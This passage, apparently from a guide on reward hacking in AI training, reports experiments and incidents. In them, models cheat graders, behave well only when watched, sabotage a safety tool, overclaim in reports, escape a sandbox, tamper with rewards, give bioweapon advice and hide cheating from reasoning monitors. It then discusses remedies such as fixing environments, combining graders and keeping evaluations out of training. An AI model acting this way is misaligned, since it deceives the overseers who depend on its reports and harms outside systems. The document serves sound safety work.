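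Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. When choosing between two ways of writing a loop, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 points towards the grader's preference, while a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack shifted 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15 points.

If the refund agent were like the late version of o3, it might confirm customers' identities only when it believed someone was scoring that step. Its results on a test it recognised would then be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary refunds.

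### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments from Anthropic's work. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

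The model also began, without being trained to, to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be well behaved. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. After further training on human preferences, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work.

The researchers then changed the instructions that the model saw during training. The wider misbehaviour got worse when the instructions strictly forbade reward hacking, and fell sharply when the model was told that hacking was acceptable. The second method is called inoculation prompting.

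The flawed grader rewards the hack whether the instructions forbid or permit it, so the model learns the hack either way. If the instructions forbid it, each rewarded attempt is also an example of disobedience, and training reinforces that too. If they permit it, the same attempt is an example of following instructions, and the model is less likely to connect cheating with sabotage or lying. This explanation of the result is a theory that the experiment supports but does not prove.

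It doesn't conflict with the finding that bans reduced cheating in Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, because those agents had finished training and a ban was only an instruction. Training an agent under a ban is dangerous when a faulty grader keeps rewarding it for breaking the ban. The owner should still keep the limits in her contract.

### How far to trust permissive wording

Two outside groups have repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, and they disagree about the remedy. Jose and Stastny measured misbehaviour with an automated auditor and two invented dilemmas, one of which let the model frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat misbehaved more, but those that cheated under permissive instructions scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

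Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of Britain's AISI, saw no such benefit in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* sums up their result as consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misbehaviour beyond it. On average, the rate of misbehaviour was highest with the instruction asking the model to hack. But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars make that comparison hard to interpret. If cheating rarely leads to other misbehaviour in a given model, permissive wording can prevent little.

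Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults, then ran the usual training without permissive instructions. The model's answers described reward hacking favorably, even when they were challenged, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's statements about a rule to predict what it will learn from being rewarded for breaking it.

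In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubted that inoculation prompting and similar techniques overcome the overselling and skipped work he saw in Claude. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already used inoculation prompting in training Claude, so the models he criticized may well have been trained with it. But the experiments measured sabotage and deception after blatant cheating, while he was describing reports that make sloppy work look good. Permissive wording could prevent sabotage and deception without changing how models report sloppy work.

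Inoculation doesn't stop the model from learning the hack, and Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still cheated. Inoculation also requires the instructions to name the hack. This is easy when a program skips its tests but much harder when a report leaves out the difficult part, because the people writing the instructions may not know that the grader rewards the omission. Inoculation is therefore a backup to use while someone is still trying to fix the criteria.

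### What happened in real training

In the November experiment, the model received hints about how to cheat. A second experiment, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), relied on flaws that had arisen unintentionally. Researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments. In some, a model had cheated during an actual training run, and reviewers had found the others to be open to cheating.

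The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and would do harm to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off system where it was supposed to work, and attacked other companies' systems. It tampered with its own reward, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and kept trying to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

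Both experiments included loopholes on purpose, and in the second, a single run concentrated flaws that would normally be spread among many sound environments. Neither can show how much effect a few undetected flaws would have in ordinary training. In the later tests, a second language model simulated the result of every tool call, so the tested model may have behaved differently than it would on real systems.

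Anthropic reports that in February 2026, during ordinary training of its model Mythos Preview, engineers noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version and changed the environments.

In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and put those back only after fixing them. Automated monitors had caught some of the flaws earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

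In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its audits of the finished model before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour that severe. It has since added a test in which a misconfigured task has no permitted solution, much like the impossible request in the shop's tests.

### Rubrics as rewards

For work that no program can check, developers can train on rubric scores. The reward is a weighted average of the grader's verdicts:

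reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is the verdict on criterion j, such as 1 for met and 0 for not met, and wⱼ is its weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary automatic check is the special case with one criterion and a weight of 1. The rest of the training stays the same, so a report that scores 0.75 becomes more likely when its group averages 0.6.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study that combined automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, and got better results than with either alone. Another study used rubrics in mathematics to penalise unsound steps that happened to reach the right answer, which a check on the answer alone would accept.

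But an agent can also exploit each line of a rubric. The owner's rubric for the monthly returns report gives 20 points out of 100 for stating how many requests the agent read. If the grader doesn't compare that number with the trajectory, "I read all 230 requests" earns the 20 points whether or not it is true. A fixed agent might occasionally overclaim as a result. In training, every report with the sentence scores higher than an otherwise equal report without it, so the agent soon includes it in every report.

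This has happened in practice. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment with confessions, a model trained against a weak grader earned rising scores while its accuracy fell. Mythos Preview's disclaimers in 2026 are an example of the same problem, with a reward meant to encourage honesty. It could also arise in the shop's partial-completion report, where an agent that earns credit for listing uncertain points will learn to list everything as uncertain. These cases show that models learn to score well with such graders, but they don't show how often this happens with a carefully written rubric.

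Hard minimums work well for accepting or rejecting a report, but they can stall training. If every report in a group fails the minimum and scores zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, like the robot arm that was rewarded only for a finished stack. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from, but also more ways to score well without finishing the work. One compromise is to give partial credit only for steps a program can verify, such as each citation that supports its reason.

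### Repair the environment first

The most direct remedy is to remove the loophole. Thaman compared ordinary test environments with versions that protected the scoring files, limited which files the agent could read, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. These protections reduced shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. However, these agents were not being trained, and an agent in training has far more attempts to find any loopholes that remain.

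The engineering is manageable for a team with one checking program. A company with thousands of environments may have to go a month without changes, as Anthropic did, and someone still has to take the warnings seriously.

### Combine graders that fail in different ways

Suppose two graders each pass 20% of bad work. If their mistakes are independent and work must satisfy both, only 4% of bad work gets through. But if each also fails 5% of good work, the pair fails almost 10% of it. If both graders are language models that overrate work that sounds confident, their mistakes are not independent, and the second may catch almost none of the bad work the first one passes.

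A payment record and a judgement of the message's tone make a better pair, because wording that sways the tone judgement has no effect on the payment record. As with hard minimums, the owner should require both to pass instead of averaging them. Even then, training will favour whatever falls in the remaining 4%.

### Keep one evaluation out of training

The owner also needs a score that never affects the reward. In this invented run, the training grader and Priya judge the same 200 requests at each stage.

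| Training updates | Passed by the training grader | Right according to Priya |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 60% |
| 100 | 74% | 71% |
| 200 | 83% | 76% |
| 300 | 93% | 68% |

The two scores rise together for the first 100 updates. By update 200, the gap between them has widened from 3 points to 7, which is a reason to read the requests where they disagree. By update 300, the training score is at its highest but the work is getting worse, so the owner should stop training, go back to an earlier version and repair the grader before continuing.

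Four rounds of 200 checks would take Priya half a year at her usual 30 a week. The owner can reduce this work by checking smaller samples and concentrating on requests that the training grader passed, but she would then take longer to notice a problem.

She also has to avoid overusing the separate evaluation. If she trains fifty versions and keeps the one that scores highest on Priya's sample, she is selecting for that sample, and the winner's score will start to overstate its quality. She should save some requests for a final check. Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest drawing the requests from ordinary work, so that the agent has no sign that anyone will grade its work.

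### Penalise cheating with care

In *Steering RL Training*, penalizing attempts flagged as hacks reduced cheating more than leaving them out of training. But when the monitors were inaccurate, penalties also did more damage to the model's programming ability, presumably because honest work was penalized too. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor itself.

The shop's scoring shows how that can happen. With a penalty of k = 1, a crude false claim that the checker catches 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, and a well-disguised one that it catches 10% of the time earns 0.8. An agent that finishes 60% of requests and honestly hands over the rest earns 0.72. Training would remove the crude claims and reinforce the disguised ones, so the owner would see fewer detected false claims.

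A higher penalty helps somewhat. With k = 2, the disguised claim earns 0.7, slightly less than honest work, but a better disguise would earn more. Penalties are therefore safest where detection is nearly certain, as with a missing payment.

The same worry applies to an agent's written reasoning, where reviewers often first notice cheating. If the reward depends on that reasoning, the model may learn to leave evidence of cheating out of it. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the reasoning for this reason, but found in spring 2026 that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident. When it later added a monitor to its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection.

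The owner could do something similar by having Priya read a sample of the agent's reasoning and keeping her findings out of the score. When Priya finds a trick, the owner fixes the check that missed it and retrains from a version of the agent that had not yet learned the trick. This is slower than penalizing the agent, but the agent gains nothing by hiding the next trick from Priya.
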